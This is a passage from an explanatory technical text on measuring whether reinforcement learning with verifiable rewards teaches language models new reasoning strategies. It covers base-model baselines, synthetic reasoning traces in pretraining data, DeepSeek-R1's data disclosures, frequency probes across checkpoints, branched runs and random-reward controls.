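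A poor template makes later training look more effective than it was. Liu and colleagues trained the 1.5B model with each template, and with a suitable set of questions all the runs averaged about 40% over the five benchmarks. Before training, the model had scored 7.9% with R1-Zero's template and 33.1% with no template. The run with R1-Zero's template therefore gained about 32 points, but about 25 of those only restored the accuracy the model already had without a template. The measured rate of a strategy can rise in the same way. Suppose that only 10% of a base model's responses attempt the problem and 4% of all its responses contain a check, so that it checks in 40% of its attempts. If it attempts every problem after training and checks in 60% of its responses, much of the rise from 4% to 60% comes from learning to attempt the problem.

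DeepSeek-V3-Base already reflected before reinforcement learning. Liu and colleagues ran the 685-billion-parameter model on 500 MATH questions with R1-Zero's template and found what they call a "decent amount" of self-reflection. On a question about Pascal's triangle, the model wrote "Wait, I'm overthinking. Let's try again", then gave a correct formula for the number of entries in the first $n$ rows. So DeepSeek's claim that reflection emerged from interaction with the environment cannot mean that the base model never reflected.

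It is harder to say how rare reflection was, because the follow-up study counts a question as reflective if at least one of eight responses contains reflection. If each response had a 4% chance of containing reflection, about 28% of questions would count. Comparing a question-level figure for the base model with a response-level figure for the trained model would therefore greatly overstate how often the base model reflects relative to the trained one.

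The follow-up also casts doubt on the pilot's one negative result. The pilot found no reflective phrases in Llama 3.1-8B's responses, which would be a strong result if all 40,000 responses were informative. But Llama models often wrote "think again" in the follow-up, which used a revised list of phrases and a slightly different version of R1-Zero's template. The pilot's result had depended on the prompt and the phrases the team searched for, so more samples would not have corrected it.

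### A low rate and a later rise

R1-Zero still reflected more often than DeepSeek-V3-Base, and the increase is interesting because a habit that appears in 60% of responses is much more useful than one that appears in 4%. Any comparison of the two models has to allow for length, since the average correct response grew from 621 to 4,965 characters. Liu and colleagues trace part of this kind of growth to GRPO, which divides each response's contribution by its length and so penalises each token of a long wrong answer less than each token of a short one. They also found that on nearly half of the questions they examined, R1-Zero's reflective responses were no more accurate than its other responses.

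A model that already reflects may still have to learn when to do it. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compared the base model Qwen3-4B-Base with a version trained by reinforcement learning. On 120 AIME problems, accuracy rose from 10% to 19%, and the average number of uses of "Wait" per response rose from 0.3 to 5.7. Forcing the base model to begin with "Alright" recovered 35% of the gain in accuracy. The base model could write "Wait" with or without prompting, but inserting such words by fixed rules did not reproduce the benefit of the trained model's later choices about how to continue.

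After this reply, the team can still make the weaker claim, provided that the rise holds up in a comparison with other environments. It cannot claim that training introduced checking, because the model already checked. Training may still have taught something narrower, such as checking systems of three equations or checking when the first answer was wrong. To test this, the team needs a separate baseline for each case, because the overall rate may not show the change at all. *Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory* (2026) reports almost the same frequency of backtracking before and after reinforcement learning, but the trained model did more of its backtracking on problems that it could solve.

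## Synthetic reasoning traces in pretraining data

The algebra team's baseline measures how often its base model checks an answer, but doesn't show where the model learned to do so. Modern pretraining data contains text written by other language models, which can include worked solutions with checks, false starts and corrections. A base model trained on these *synthetic reasoning traces* may have picked up the habit of checking from an earlier model that learned it through reinforcement learning.

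### How traces reach a base model

Some developers add traces on purpose, as Ettinger and colleagues did in Olmo 3's mid-training mix. They drew the mix's 100 billion tokens from a pool of about 2 trillion tokens of specialised data. The mix is less than 2% of the text the model trained on, but if traces made up only 1% of the mix and averaged 5,000 tokens each, the model would have seen 200,000 of them.

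Ettinger and colleagues also compared candidate data mixes partly by "post-trainability", or how well the resulting base model responded to later training stages. A large improvement during reinforcement learning may therefore partly reflect the choice of a base model that improves easily.

Traces can also enter pretraining data by accident. DeepSeek says that it added no synthetic data to the 14.8 trillion tokens used to pretrain DeepSeek-V3-Base, but that some web pages it collected contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. Any developer that collects web pages today will pick up similar text, usually not labeled as model-written.

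For many base models, outsiders cannot tell how much synthetic reasoning text the developer used. Ettinger and colleagues point out that the leading open research on RLVR starts from models, including the Qwen models, whose developers have not released their pretraining or mid-training data.

Imitating traces can change how much a model reflects, even without a reward. *First Try Matters* (2025) built six sets of traces, with from one to six reflections per trace. It cut each trace at the chosen reflection and had a model continue it to an answer, so that no example stopped abruptly. All six sets had the same number of training tokens. After supervised fine-tuning, models trained on more reflections were more accurate and wrote longer responses. Between the one-reflection and six-reflection sets, reflection text grew by an average of 5,636 tokens per response.

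This experiment used fine-tuning on traces alone. Pretraining mixes traces with a great deal of other text, so the effect could be much weaker there. But both stages train the model to predict text, and a model can pick up a habit from examples in either.

### What traces do to the baseline

Traces can raise the measured rate above what the same model would show without them. Suppose the team's base model checks 4% of its answers, and an otherwise identical model pretrained without traces would check 0.5%. A group of eight responses has a 28% chance of containing at least one check at the 4% rate, but only a 4% chance at the 0.5% rate. Training might therefore take much longer to spread checking in the trace-free model, or might never do so. The 4% accurately describes the team's model, but the team could wrongly conclude that its environment would have the same effect on any base model of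 that size.

A low measured rate can also hide a strategy that the model has already learned. Suppose that the base model has learned two styles of solution. One is a short textbook style, in which 2% of responses contain a check. The other is a long style learned from traces, in which 95% do. If the model uses the long style for a share $q$ of its responses, its overall rate of checking is

$$0.95\,q + 0.02\,(1-q)$$

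An overall checking rate of 4% means that the model uses the long style about 2% of the time, and a rate of 60% means about 62%. Training could therefore produce the whole increase by making the long style more common, without changing how often the model checks within either style.

The first few words may determine the model's style, so a different template or a small number of updates could be enough to bring out the strategy. This may be true of the Olmo 3 base model, whose training data included thinking traces. It used checking phrases far more often when Wang and colleagues made it begin with "Okay" than with "To". The algebra team should therefore measure checking separately for each common opening, before and after training. If those rates stay the same and only the mix of openings changes, training has mostly changed which style the model uses.

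Traces can also lead a team to credit its own environment with a strategy that was learned in someone else's. DeepSeek's smaller models show how this could happen. DeepSeek fine-tuned several Qwen and Llama models on 800,000 examples generated with R1, without any reinforcement learning afterwards. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen version solved 72.6% of AIME 2024 problems, while the same base model trained without R1's examples solved 47.0% after more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning.

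If the algebra team trained that fine-tuned Qwen model and found that it often checked its work, R1's training would explain much of that behavior. The team could discover this because DeepSeek says how it made the model. If the same traces had reached a base model through a web crawl, the team might have no record of them.

Sampling the base model more thoroughly, with a suitable template, can reveal a hidden strategy. It cannot show how often the model would check its work if it had been pretrained without reasoning traces, or whether the habit of checking began with another model's reinforcement learning.

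### DeepSeek's account of V3-Base

DeepSeek's statement about its pretraining data appears in the supplement to the peer-reviewed version of *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, which *Nature* published in September 2025. According to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, the company responded to the referees' comments by clarifying what kinds of data it had used.

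DeepSeek says in the supplement that it trained V3-Base only on web pages and e-books and did not intentionally add synthetic data from OpenAI's models, even in the final phase of pretraining. It acknowledges that some web pages contained answers from OpenAI's models, and that V3-Base may have learned from these indirectly. It also says that the data contained a lot of mathematics and code, and infers that the model was exposed to "a significant volume of reasoning trace data". According to DeepSeek, this exposure let the model produce plausible solutions, and reinforcement learning could then identify and improve the good ones.

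That account describes selection more than teaching, and it fits poorly with DeepSeek's claim that reflection emerged from interaction with the environment. In the same passage, DeepSeek suggests that R1-Zero mixes English and Chinese in its reasoning because most of the pretraining data was in those languages. If pretraining can explain the language mixing, it may also help explain reflection.

The disclosure does not show that V3-Base learned reflection from a reasoning model. DeepSeek gives the model's knowledge cutoff as July 2024, and OpenAI launched o1 that September, so the OpenAI answers in the data presumably came from ordinary chat models. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, such models rarely reflect or backtrack. On a set of 2024 competition problems, GPT-4o averaged 711 tokens per response, while R1 averaged 8,793 thinking tokens.

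A habit that appears in few answers can still appear many times in 14.8 trillion tokens. If one token in 10,000 came from chat-model answers of 711 tokens each, the data would contain about 2 million such answers. If 1% of them included a correction, V3-Base would have trained on about 20,000 examples. Both shares are invented for illustration, and DeepSeek has not published the data needed to estimate the real ones.

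Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* quotes both a company statement that DeepSeek obtains proprietary datasets from third parties and the statement that V3-Base used only web pages and e-books. Both could be true, for example if the third-party data consisted of e-books or went into other models, but outsiders cannot check.

In January 2025, media reports suggested that OpenAI researchers believed DeepSeek had trained R1 on outputs from OpenAI's models. DeepSeek told the referees that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from those models, but conceded that the base model's training data would have included any AI-generated text already on the web.

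Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face, one of the referees, told the magazine that he could not completely rule out that R1 had trained on OpenAI's examples. He thought other laboratories' replications had shown that DeepSeek's method probably worked well enough without them. The replications are reasonable evidence about performance but weaker evidence about where the reflection came from, because most of the open ones started from Qwen2.5 models, which already reflected before reinforcement learning.

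Another referee, Subbarao Kambhampati of Arizona State University, explains in Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models* that if a correct answer is already among a base model's 15 or so most likely guesses, reinforcement learning can make it the most likely one. The article adds that V3-Base may have been good at guessing partly because its web data included other models' outputs.

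### The run on an older base model

DeepSeek also reports an experiment designed to rule out earlier exposure to reasoning traces. It applied reinforcement learning to Qwen2-Math-7B, which was released in August 2024, the month before o1. After about 10,000 updates, the model solved 22.3% of AIME 2024 problems and 18.1% of AIME 2025 problems. Alibaba's instruction-tuned version of the same model solved 7.9% and 4.6%. The base model could not have memorised the AIME 2025 questions during pretraining, because the competition took place after its release.

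This experiment has the advantage that anyone can verify the release date. Alibaba published the weights of Qwen2-Math-7B before o1 was available, whereas the evidence that V3-Base predates o1's outputs depends on DeepSeek's own statement of the model's cutoff.

The date rules out text from o1 and later public reasoning models, but not step-by-step solutions by people or earlier chat models. DeepSeek therefore goes too far in saying that the date ensures that the model had not seen "any reasoning trajectory data". DeepSeek also took the large amounts of mathematics and code in V3-Base's training data as a sign that V3-Base had seen many reasoning traces. By that standard, a model specialised in mathematics must have seen many too.

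The experiment also measures accuracy rather than strategies. DeepSeek concludes that the model can "autonomously develop advanced reasoning strategies", but doesn't report how often Qwen2-Math-7B reflected before or after training. It also gives no score for the base model, comparing the trained model only with the instruction-tuned version and GPT-4o. The result is good evidence that reinforcement learning can produce a capable model without traces from o1, but weak evidence that the training introduced a new reasoning strategy.

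An earlier failure suggests that the base model's training mattered. DeepSeek had first tried reinforcement learning on two unnamed models, with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters. Their responses grew longer and more repetitive, and their AIME scores did not improve meaningfully. DeepSeek attributes this to limited model capacity, but size cannot be the whole explanation, because Qwen2-Math-7B is no larger than the smaller of the two. Qwen2-Math-7B's mathematical pretraining may have made the difference, although the runs may have differed in other ways.

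### Reflection in human writing

A base model can learn to reflect without seeing synthetic traces, because human text also contains reflection. People correct themselves in forum posts, change their minds in discussions of software bugs, and notice their mistakes in lecture transcripts. DeepSeek argues that the human-written answers used for fine-tuning often leave out reflection and verification. That is plausible for polished solutions, but pretraining data also includes less polished text.

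*Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* looks for reflection at checkpoints throughout pretraining, before any reinforcement learning. It distinguishes *self-reflection*, in which a model examines its own reasoning, from *situational reflection*, in which it examines reasoning from another source. The researchers tested whether models could recover from incorrect reasoning in the prompt, and observed reflection consistently during pretraining. One example comes from a checkpoint of the 32-billion-parameter OLMo-2, an earlier Allen Institute model, after 4.8 trillion tokens of training.

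These results show that a model can reflect without undergoing reinforcement learning itself. Pretraining data can contain text by both people and other models, so the results do not establish which of them the model learned from. The test also supplies the error that the model has to notice, so the measured rate of reflection is closer to an elicited rate than to a default one.

The source of a base model's habit does not affect the claim that an environment taught the strategy. If the model already checked systems of three equations, the algebra environment did not teach it to do so, whether the model learned the habit from a textbook or from GPT-4. The source matters for predicting how the environment would affect a base model with different pretraining data. It also matters for deciding whether reinforcement learning was necessary to create the strategy at all, because a base model that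 learned it from R1's traces depended indirectly on reinforcement learning.

### Why removing test questions is not enough

Developers already filter their data to keep test questions out of training, but this *decontamination* does little to remove strategies. DeepSeek removed pretraining text that shared any sequence of ten words or symbols with a test question or its reference solution. The filter removed about 6 million texts in mathematics alone, but DeepSeek acknowledges that it can miss paraphrased questions.

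Reasoning traces for other questions pass through the filter even when it works perfectly. Suppose a test asks for the solution of $3x + 7 = 25$, and the pretraining data contains a trace for $5x - 4 = 31$. The trace reaches $x = 7$, then continues with "let me check: five times seven is 35, minus four is 31". It shares no ten-word sequence with the test question, so the filter keeps it. The model can learn from this trace to substitute its answer back into the equation, and can do the same on the test.

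For Olmo 3 RL-Zero, Ettinger and colleagues removed reinforcement learning questions that overlapped with the pretraining and mid-training data. This guards against rewarding a model for memorised answers. Memorisation is one explanation for reports that random rewards can work as well as correct ones. But the filter changes only the questions, and RL-Zero starts from the same Olmo 3 base model, which has already trained on the thinking traces.

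Filtering out the strategies themselves would be much harder. A developer could delete every document containing "let me check" or "wait", but this would remove a lot of human writing and still miss checks that are phrased differently. If a model trained on the remaining data checked its work less often, the developer would not know whether the cause was the missing traces or the missing human text.

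### Older models, open data and twins

The algebra team could follow DeepSeek and start from a base model released before o1. This would exclude traces from public reasoning models, but not answers from chat models. To exclude most of those too, the team would need a model from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Base models from that period may solve too few of the problems to give GRPO much to reinforce, and a failure could be due to either their weakness at mathematics or the absence of traces.

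Open training data allows a more direct approach. Ettinger and colleagues note that researchers can trace Olmo 3's reasoning back to the text it trained on. The team could read samples from the sources known to contain thinking traces. Searching all the data for checks would again produce many false positives. A mix of 100 billion tokens contains 100 million passages of 1,000 tokens, and if few contained a real check, a judge with a specificity of 97% would wrongly flag about 3 million of them. Even a judge that identified checks accurately could not tell whether a person or a model had written an unlabelled web page.

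The best control is to train two base models, one with synthetic reasoning traces in its pretraining data and one without, and put both through the same environment. The model without traces should train on the same amount of text, preferably solutions to the same problems with the checks and false starts removed. Otherwise a difference between the models could come from the extra mathematics in the traces.

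Twins can cost less than two complete models because they can share everything before mid-training. For the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues did two mid-training runs of 100 billion tokens in parallel, on 512 GPUs each. The runs took about a day and a half, including evaluation and merging the results. One such run needs at most about 18,000 GPU-hours, or $37,000 at their assumed price of $2 an hour. Repeating the initial pretraining would take nearly a million GPU-hours and cost about $2 million. The team would also have to pay for a second round of reinforcement learning.

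Suppose checking rises from 4% to 60% in the twin with traces and from 0.5% to 10% in the other. The environment can then increase checking without the added traces, but most of the 56-point rise depends on them. If both twins instead reach 60%, the traces were not needed for the final result, although they may have made training faster.

The checkpoints that Ettinger and colleagues released allow a comparison that takes less compute. The team could run reinforcement learning twice, once from the Olmo 3 checkpoint before mid-training and once from the finished base model. But mid-training added mathematics, code and instruction data as well as the traces, so this comparison would measure the effect of the whole stage and not of the traces alone. Both checkpoints would also have trained on the same web pages, including any that contained answers from other models. Only a separate pretraining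 run on different data could exclude those pages.

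## Following the strategy's frequency through training

The algebra team's third premise is that checking became more common during training. The team measured a rate of 4% before training and 60% after, which supports the premise only if it took both measurements in the same way. The team also has to measure the checkpoints in between to find out whether the increase came in the first 20 steps or the last 20, or whether the rate reached 80% and then fell.

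### The same questions at every checkpoint

The team needs a fixed set of *probe prompts*, for example 500 algebra problems that the model never trains on. At every checkpoint, the model answers each problem once with the same template, temperature and length limit. The same judge then looks for checks in the answers. Only the model's weights differ between checkpoints, so any change in the frequency of checks larger than sampling error comes from training.

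The early checkpoints should be close together, because a strategy can spread within a few dozen steps. Saving one every five steps for the first 100 steps means collecting 10,000 probe responses. A training run with 128 prompts per step and eight rollouts per prompt generates that many responses in about ten steps, so the probes add little compute.

At each checkpoint, the team should record both the share of responses that contain a check and the number of checks per 1,000 tokens, since the share can rise just because responses get longer. *Rethinking RL Scaling for Vision Language Models* (2025) tracks 15 reflective words through training but treats word counts as insufficient, so it also reports the share of correct and incorrect responses that contain these words, and the accuracy of responses with and without them. Comparing these figures across checkpoints also requires care, because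 the model solves harder problems as it improves. Its correct responses at step 500 therefore come from a different mix of problems than those at step 50.

The probes are needed even though checks could be counted in the training rollouts, because the tasks often change during a run and this can affect how often the model checks. *SRPO* (2025), from Kuaishou's Kwaipilot team, describes training Qwen2.5-32B on mathematics and code. The team counted responses with words for rechecking ("recheck", "rethink"), hesitation ("wait", "but") or exploring ("another method"), and found that reflection and backtracking gradually became more frequent. The counts appear to come from training responses. After each pass through the data, the team removed the problems that the model had solved in every rollout, and after step 840 it added coding tasks.

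Removing easy problems can raise the strategy's measured frequency even if the model does not change. Suppose a model reflects on 20% of easy problems and 60% of hard ones. If the training set contains equal numbers of each, the overall rate is 40%. Removing four fifths of the easy problems raises it to 53%. Adding code can lower the rate. The Kwaipilot team found that training on code alone led to much shorter responses with little explicit reasoning. The increase in the team's curves may well be real, but only a fixed set of probes could separate it from the effects of changes in the data.

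### The curve that selection alone produces

A strategy that training only selects can still seem to appear out of nowhere. Let $p_t$ be the share of responses that use the strategy at step $t$. Let $\Delta$ be its reward advantage, meaning how much more reward responses with the strategy earn on average than responses without it, and let $\eta$ be the step size. If each step multiplies the odds of using the strategy by $e^{\eta\Delta}$, then

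$$\frac{p_{t+1}}{1-p_{t+1}} = \frac{p_t}{1-p_t}\,e^{\eta\Delta}$$

Taking logarithms and adding up the steps gives

$$\ln\frac{p_t}{1-p_t} = \ln\frac{p_0}{1-p_0} + \eta\Delta\,t$$

The left-hand side is the *log-odds* of the strategy. It rises in a straight line, so the strategy's share follows an S-shaped curve. The table uses a starting rate of 0.1% and $\eta\Delta = 0.1$. Its last column shows a slower update, explained below.

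| Share of responses | Log-odds | Step | Step with plain policy gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | −6.9 | 0 | 0 |
| 1% | −4.6 | 23 | about 9,050 |
| 10% | −2.2 | 47 | about 10,000 |
| 50% | 0 | 69 | about 10,130 |
| 90% | 2.2 | 91 | about 10,260 |

On an ordinary plot, the strategy seems absent for about the first 25 steps and then takes over between steps 47 and 91. The reward favours the strategy equally throughout, and nothing special happens at step 47, so a sudden rise is not evidence that the environment taught the strategy. Widely spaced checkpoints make the rise look even more abrupt. With one checkpoint every 50 steps, the team would see frequencies of 0.1%, 13% and 96%.

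The starting rate mostly determines when the rise comes. Zhu and colleagues measured a 0.6% default rate of reflection in Qwen2.5-1.5B. Starting from that rate, the same update would reach 50% at step 51 instead of step 69.

*There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (Yinuo Liu, 2026) derives the multiplicative rule for any number of strategies. A strategy's *fitness* $f_j$ is its average chance of solving a training problem, and after training time $\tau$ its share is proportional to its original share times $e^{\tau f_j}$. The ratio of any two strategies' shares therefore grows or shrinks exponentially over training, at a rate set by the difference in their fitness. The rule is exact for natural policy gradient, an idealised training method. Liu also shows that GRPO stays close to the same family of mixtures, but this comparison picks the best-fitting mixture at each point, so it does not establish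 how many steps GRPO takes to reach a given mixture.

Timing matters because simpler updates are much slower when a strategy is rare. Plain policy gradient follows the slope of the average reward, which adds $\eta\Delta\,p(1-p)$ to the log-odds at each step. The factor $p(1-p)$ is 0.25 when half of the responses use the strategy and about 0.001 when one in a thousand does. The model rarely samples a rare strategy, so training rarely reinforces it. In the table's last column, the share takes about 9,000 steps to reach 1% but then climbs from 10% to 90% in fewer than 300, so slow selection looks even more like sudden emergence than fast selection does.

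This may help explain a result in *SAGE* (2026), which uses keyword detectors to count reasoning patterns in correct solutions. Ordinary GRPO substantially increased common patterns, such as writing out a problem's constraints. Proof by contradiction stayed extremely rare, and increased markedly only when the researchers added a method that explores more branches of a solution. But a low reward advantage would also keep a pattern rare, and the frequencies alone are not enough to distinguish the two explanations.

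Real training departs from the straight line in other ways. The derivation treats the strategies as separate quantities, but a language model uses the same weights for all of them. An update that makes "let me check" more likely on linear equations may also make it more likely on geometry problems, or encourage backtracking. This can speed up or slow down a strategy's rise, so a bend in the log-odds doesn't prove teaching either. The derivation also holds $\Delta$ constant. *Reshaping Reasoning in LLMs* (2025), which compares models before and after reinforcement learning, gives some support for this. The trained models used the more successful reasoning patterns more often, while each pattern's success rate sometimes stayed stable, most clearly in the Countdown number game. The paper also describes a second kind of run, where the model goes through a long "entanglement" stage before it settles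 on the best pattern.

### Reflective words in R1-Zero

DeepSeek's best evidence that R1-Zero's reasoning changed during training is a count, in an appendix to *DeepSeek-R1*, of how often the model used ten words. Three experts proposed the words, which include "wait", "mistake", "verify" and "check", but also the common words "however" and "but". The count rose gradually to between five and seven times its initial level. DeepSeek takes this as a sign that reinforcement learning plays a key role in producing long reasoning.

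Longer responses could account for much of this increase, since Liu and colleagues found that correct responses grew eightfold in length. If DeepSeek counted reflective words per response, and the responses it counted grew in length by a similar factor, those words became slightly less frequent per character.

The word "wait" was nearly absent early in training, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and spiked after step 8,000. DeepSeek calls this an "aha moment" and presents it as a distinct change in reasoning. But a steady preference for responses with "wait" could produce the same shape, as the selection curve shows.

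At almost the same time, at step 8,200, DeepSeek also raised the maximum response length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens, and it says that accuracy and response length jumped as a result. The model could now finish, and earn reward for, responses that the old limit would have cut off. That alone could make a word more common if it tends to appear late in long responses. If the spike began before step 8,200, the new limit cannot have started it, though it may have made it larger. DeepSeek could check this by sampling saved checkpoints from before and after that step with the same prompts and the same length limit.

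Reflective words do not always increase during reinforcement learning. *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025) counts responses containing "rethink", "recheck" or "recalculate" on six fixed sets of mathematics problems, which is close to the probe procedure. For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B trained on a single problem, the count increased late in training, after the model had overfitted that problem. For the same model trained on about 1,200 problems, the count fell slightly, along with response length. d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro likewise found no increase when they counted only strictly defined changes of method.

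### A similar rise without reinforcement learning

Supervised fine-tuning can produce an even steeper curve. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-14B-Base on 20,480 mathematics solutions with long reasoning traces from a larger model. At each checkpoint, the researchers sampled responses to LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, and counted cues for backtracking and verification per 1,000 tokens:

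| Step | Accuracy | Average length in tokens | Backtracking (correct / incorrect) | Verification (correct / incorrect) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 37.5% | 765 | 0.00 / 0.00 | 3.33 / 1.98 |
| 20 | 14.8% | 14,600 | 2.19 / 0.90 | 10.81 / 1.88 |
| 40 | 37.4% | 22,100 | 18.59 / 17.18 | 10.10 / 5.06 |
| 160 | 48.3% | 15,700 | 11.65 / 10.63 | 10.95 / 4.80 |
| 640 | 55.1% | 12,500 | 8.16 / 10.37 | 6.74 / 4.01 |

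Between steps 20 and 40, the overall rate of backtracking cues increased about fifteenfold, although the model had by then seen only half of the examples, once each. The pattern was similar on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Backtracking cues in correct responses rose from 0.44 per 1,000 tokens in the base model to 14.73 at step 40, then fell to 9.24 by the end of training.

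Backtracking cues were most frequent at step 40, when the model's accuracy on the programming problems had only just returned to the base model's level. Accuracy then rose by 18 points while the cues became about half as frequent. On one geometry problem, the step-40 model repeatedly wrote that it was stuck but never went back to a simpler approach, and it ran out of tokens without an answer. So at least some of the cues at the peak appeared without the model backtracking.

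In the same table, the size of the increase depends heavily on the unit, so a report that gave only the per-token or only the per-response figure would mislead readers. Between the base model and the last checkpoint, verification cues rose from about 2 to 68 per response, or 37-fold. If correct and incorrect responses had similar lengths, the cues rose from about 2.4 to 5.5 per 1,000 tokens, a little more than twofold.

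Fine-tuning probably makes a strategy like backtracking more frequent only if the example traces contain it. *Provable Benefits of RLVR over SFT for Reasoning Models* (2026) analyses a simplified model that searches for a path through a graph. Fine-tuning on shortest paths, which contain no wrong turns, may not teach the model to step back from a dead end, but reinforcement learning can, because the model's own attempts include dead ends. If the algebra team fine-tuned its model on long traces before reinforcement learning, the team's frequency curve should start before the fine-tuning and mark where each stage begins.

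### Checks that spoil correct answers

A check can also turn a correct answer into a wrong one. Qwen Pilot (2026), a group at Alibaba, trained Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO, a variant of GRPO, and read the responses that the model produced during training. Alongside the expected corrections, the group found what it calls "Oops Moments". In one, the model had a correct result, wrote "Wait, let me double check...", introduced irrelevant conditions about graphs and ended with the wrong answer, 15. In another, it re-examined sound reasoning and changed its answer to 17. The group describes these moments as prevalent. Liu and colleagues had already seen the same behavior in base models, which suggests that training on final answers does not reliably remove it.

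Such errors affect the frequency curve because they change how much reward checking brings. Let $a$ be the chance that the model's first answer is correct, $f$ the chance that a check fixes a wrong answer, and $s$ the chance that it spoils a correct one. The average gain from checking is

$$(1-a)\,f - a\,s$$

With $f = 20\%$ and $s = 5\%$, checking raises accuracy by 10 percentage points when 40% of first answers are correct, leaves it unchanged when 80% are correct, and lowers it by 2.5 points when 90% are correct. A model can therefore learn to check more often early in training, then less often as its first answers improve, even though its checks have become no worse.

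A better competing strategy can also cause a reversal. Suppose 1% of responses use checking, 0.1% use a still better method, and the rest use neither. Each step multiplies the odds of checking relative to those other responses by $e^{0.1}$, and the odds of the better method by $e^{0.2}$. Checking rises to about 14% near step 35 and falls to about 2% by step 60. It declines because the better method displaces it, even though checking still earns more reward than the original way of answering.

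### Timing, order and lost strategies

The timing of changes in a strategy's frequency can rule out some causes. If checking had already reached 50% before the team introduced a new reward, that reward did not cause the first part of the rise. Timing can also rule out the strategy as the cause of an earlier improvement. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that R1-Zero quickly reached 90–95% accuracy on the easier MATH problems, while "wait" was nearly absent early in training, so the later surge in "wait" cannot explain those early gains. It might still have contributed to the gains on the hardest problems, where accuracy rose from about 55% to 90% over the run.

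The team can learn more by plotting the elicited rate alongside the default rate. Cui, Long and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Knows Another Way*, did something similar with Qwen2.5 models. They grouped the models' solutions into strategies by their internal activations, kept the groups fixed, and sampled later checkpoints with and without an instruction to use each strategy. Their measure of *internalisation* compares the rise in uninstructed use with the gap that the instruction originally produced:

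$$\frac{\text{default rate now} - \text{default rate at start}}{\text{elicited rate at start} - \text{default rate at start}}$$

If the algebra team's model checked 90% of its answers when instructed to before training, a rise in its default rate from 4% to 60% closes 56/86 (0.65), or about two thirds, of the original gap between its default and instructed rates.

Cui and colleagues found that some strategies followed this pattern during ordinary RLVR. For others, the model stopped following the instruction to use the strategy before it had begun to use it unprompted. A plot of the default rate would not show this loss. For example, the rate of checking might stay at 4% without an instruction while falling from 90% to 30% with one.

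The curve from a single run cannot show what caused the rise, however detailed it is, because accuracy, response length, formatting and the model's other habits all change together. The update rule can make a large difference even when the tasks are held constant. In *From P(y|x) to P(y)*, Tan, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on the MATH dataset with a method that uses only wrong answers and lowers their probability without reference to the question. After 20 steps, the model produced 6.5 times as many reflections as before and nearly 15 times as many changes of direction. Ordinary GRPO produced far fewer after 25 steps on the same problems. Someone who saw only the first run could easily have attributed the increase to the problems.

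### Branching a run into two environments

To test whether the environment is making the strategy more frequent, the team can copy the weights, the optimiser's internal state and any reference model at a checkpoint. One copy continues training on the algebra problems and the other switches to logic puzzles, with the same algorithm and number of steps. Both then answer the same probe prompts. Because the copies were identical at the checkpoint, any later difference between them comes from the environments or from chance. Repeating each branch with different random seeds shows how large the chance differences are.

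In the earlier example, checking reaches 10% at step 47. If the algebra branch reaches 50% at step 69 and the logic branch reaches 25%, the log-odds of checking have risen by 2.2 in the algebra branch and 1.1 in the logic branch. About half of the algebra branch's rise in log-odds would therefore have happened without further algebra problems. If both branches reach 50%, the rise after step 47 didn't depend on the problems being algebra.

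The team should branch while the strategy is still spreading. At step 91, 90% of responses contain a check, and the logic branch might stay at 90% only because its rewards give the model no reason to stop checking. Branching then would provide little evidence about what made checking spread. Even with an early branch, both copies have already trained on algebra for 47 steps, so algebra may have been necessary to start checking even if it continues to rise on logic puzzles.

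Tan and colleagues used a similar design. They trained first with their wrong-answer method, then continued from the resulting checkpoint with ordinary reinforcement learning. But they changed the update rule rather than the environment, and their main comparison was with runs that used standard methods from the start, so the models had different training histories.

A branch could also settle the question about "wait" in R1-Zero. DeepSeek would return to the checkpoint at step 8,200, continue training once with the doubled length limit and once with the old one, and sample from both with identical settings. At that checkpoint, 2,200 of the 10,400 steps remained. If every step used the same amount of compute, the extra branch would take about 21,000 GPU-hours, compared with 101,000 for the full run. That would be $43,000 at DeepSeek's assumed rental price. The true figure would probably be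 higher, since responses were longer late in training.

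## Changing the environment and keeping the model

The algebra team's fourth premise is that checking would have risen less in another environment. To test it, the team has to run an *environment ablation*, which means changing one part of the environment and training the same base model again with the same algorithm and number of steps. The result is evidence only about the part that was changed, so a run with a different prompt is no evidence about the reward.

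### Subtracting a random-reward run

The most common control assigns each response a reward of 1 or 0 by coin flip, so the reward contains no information about which answers are correct. The model still trains on the algebra problems, with the same template and length limit.

Suppose that checking rises from 4% to 60% with real rewards and from 4% to 35% with random ones. The team could then credit only 25 of the 56 percentage points to rewarding correct answers, because the other 31 appear even when correct answers earn no more than wrong ones.

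This subtraction assumes that the two effects add in percentage points. On the log-odds scale, where steady selection produces a straight line, the total rise is 3.58, and the random run accounts for 2.56 of it. The information in the reward then accounts for 29% of the rise, compared with 45% in percentage points. Neither scale is the correct one, so the team should report both.

The comparison with random rewards also assumes that the runs differ only in whether the reward carries information about correctness. With coin flips, only one in 128 groups of eight answers has identical scores and so produces no learning signal. With real rewards, a problem that the model solves 95% of the time produces eight correct answers, and so no signal, about two thirds of the time. The random run therefore updates the model on easy problems that the real run mostly skips. A closer control is to score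 each group with the real checker and then shuffle the scores among its answers. This preserves the number of 1s and 0s in each group and removes only the link between score and answer.

Finally, one random run may not be typical, because chance sets the direction of each update. If three random runs ended at 15%, 35% and 55%, the average would still be 35%, but a 95% confidence interval for the remaining 25 points would extend from about −25 to 75, even if the 60% were exact.

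On average, coin-flip rewards give responses with a check the same advantage as responses without one. A large, repeatable rise in checking would therefore be surprising, but something close to it has happened.

### Random rewards and code in Qwen2.5-Math

*Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li et al., 2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on a set of mathematics problems and varied the reward. After 300 steps, accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 29.1 points with rewards for correct answers and by 21.4 points with random rewards.

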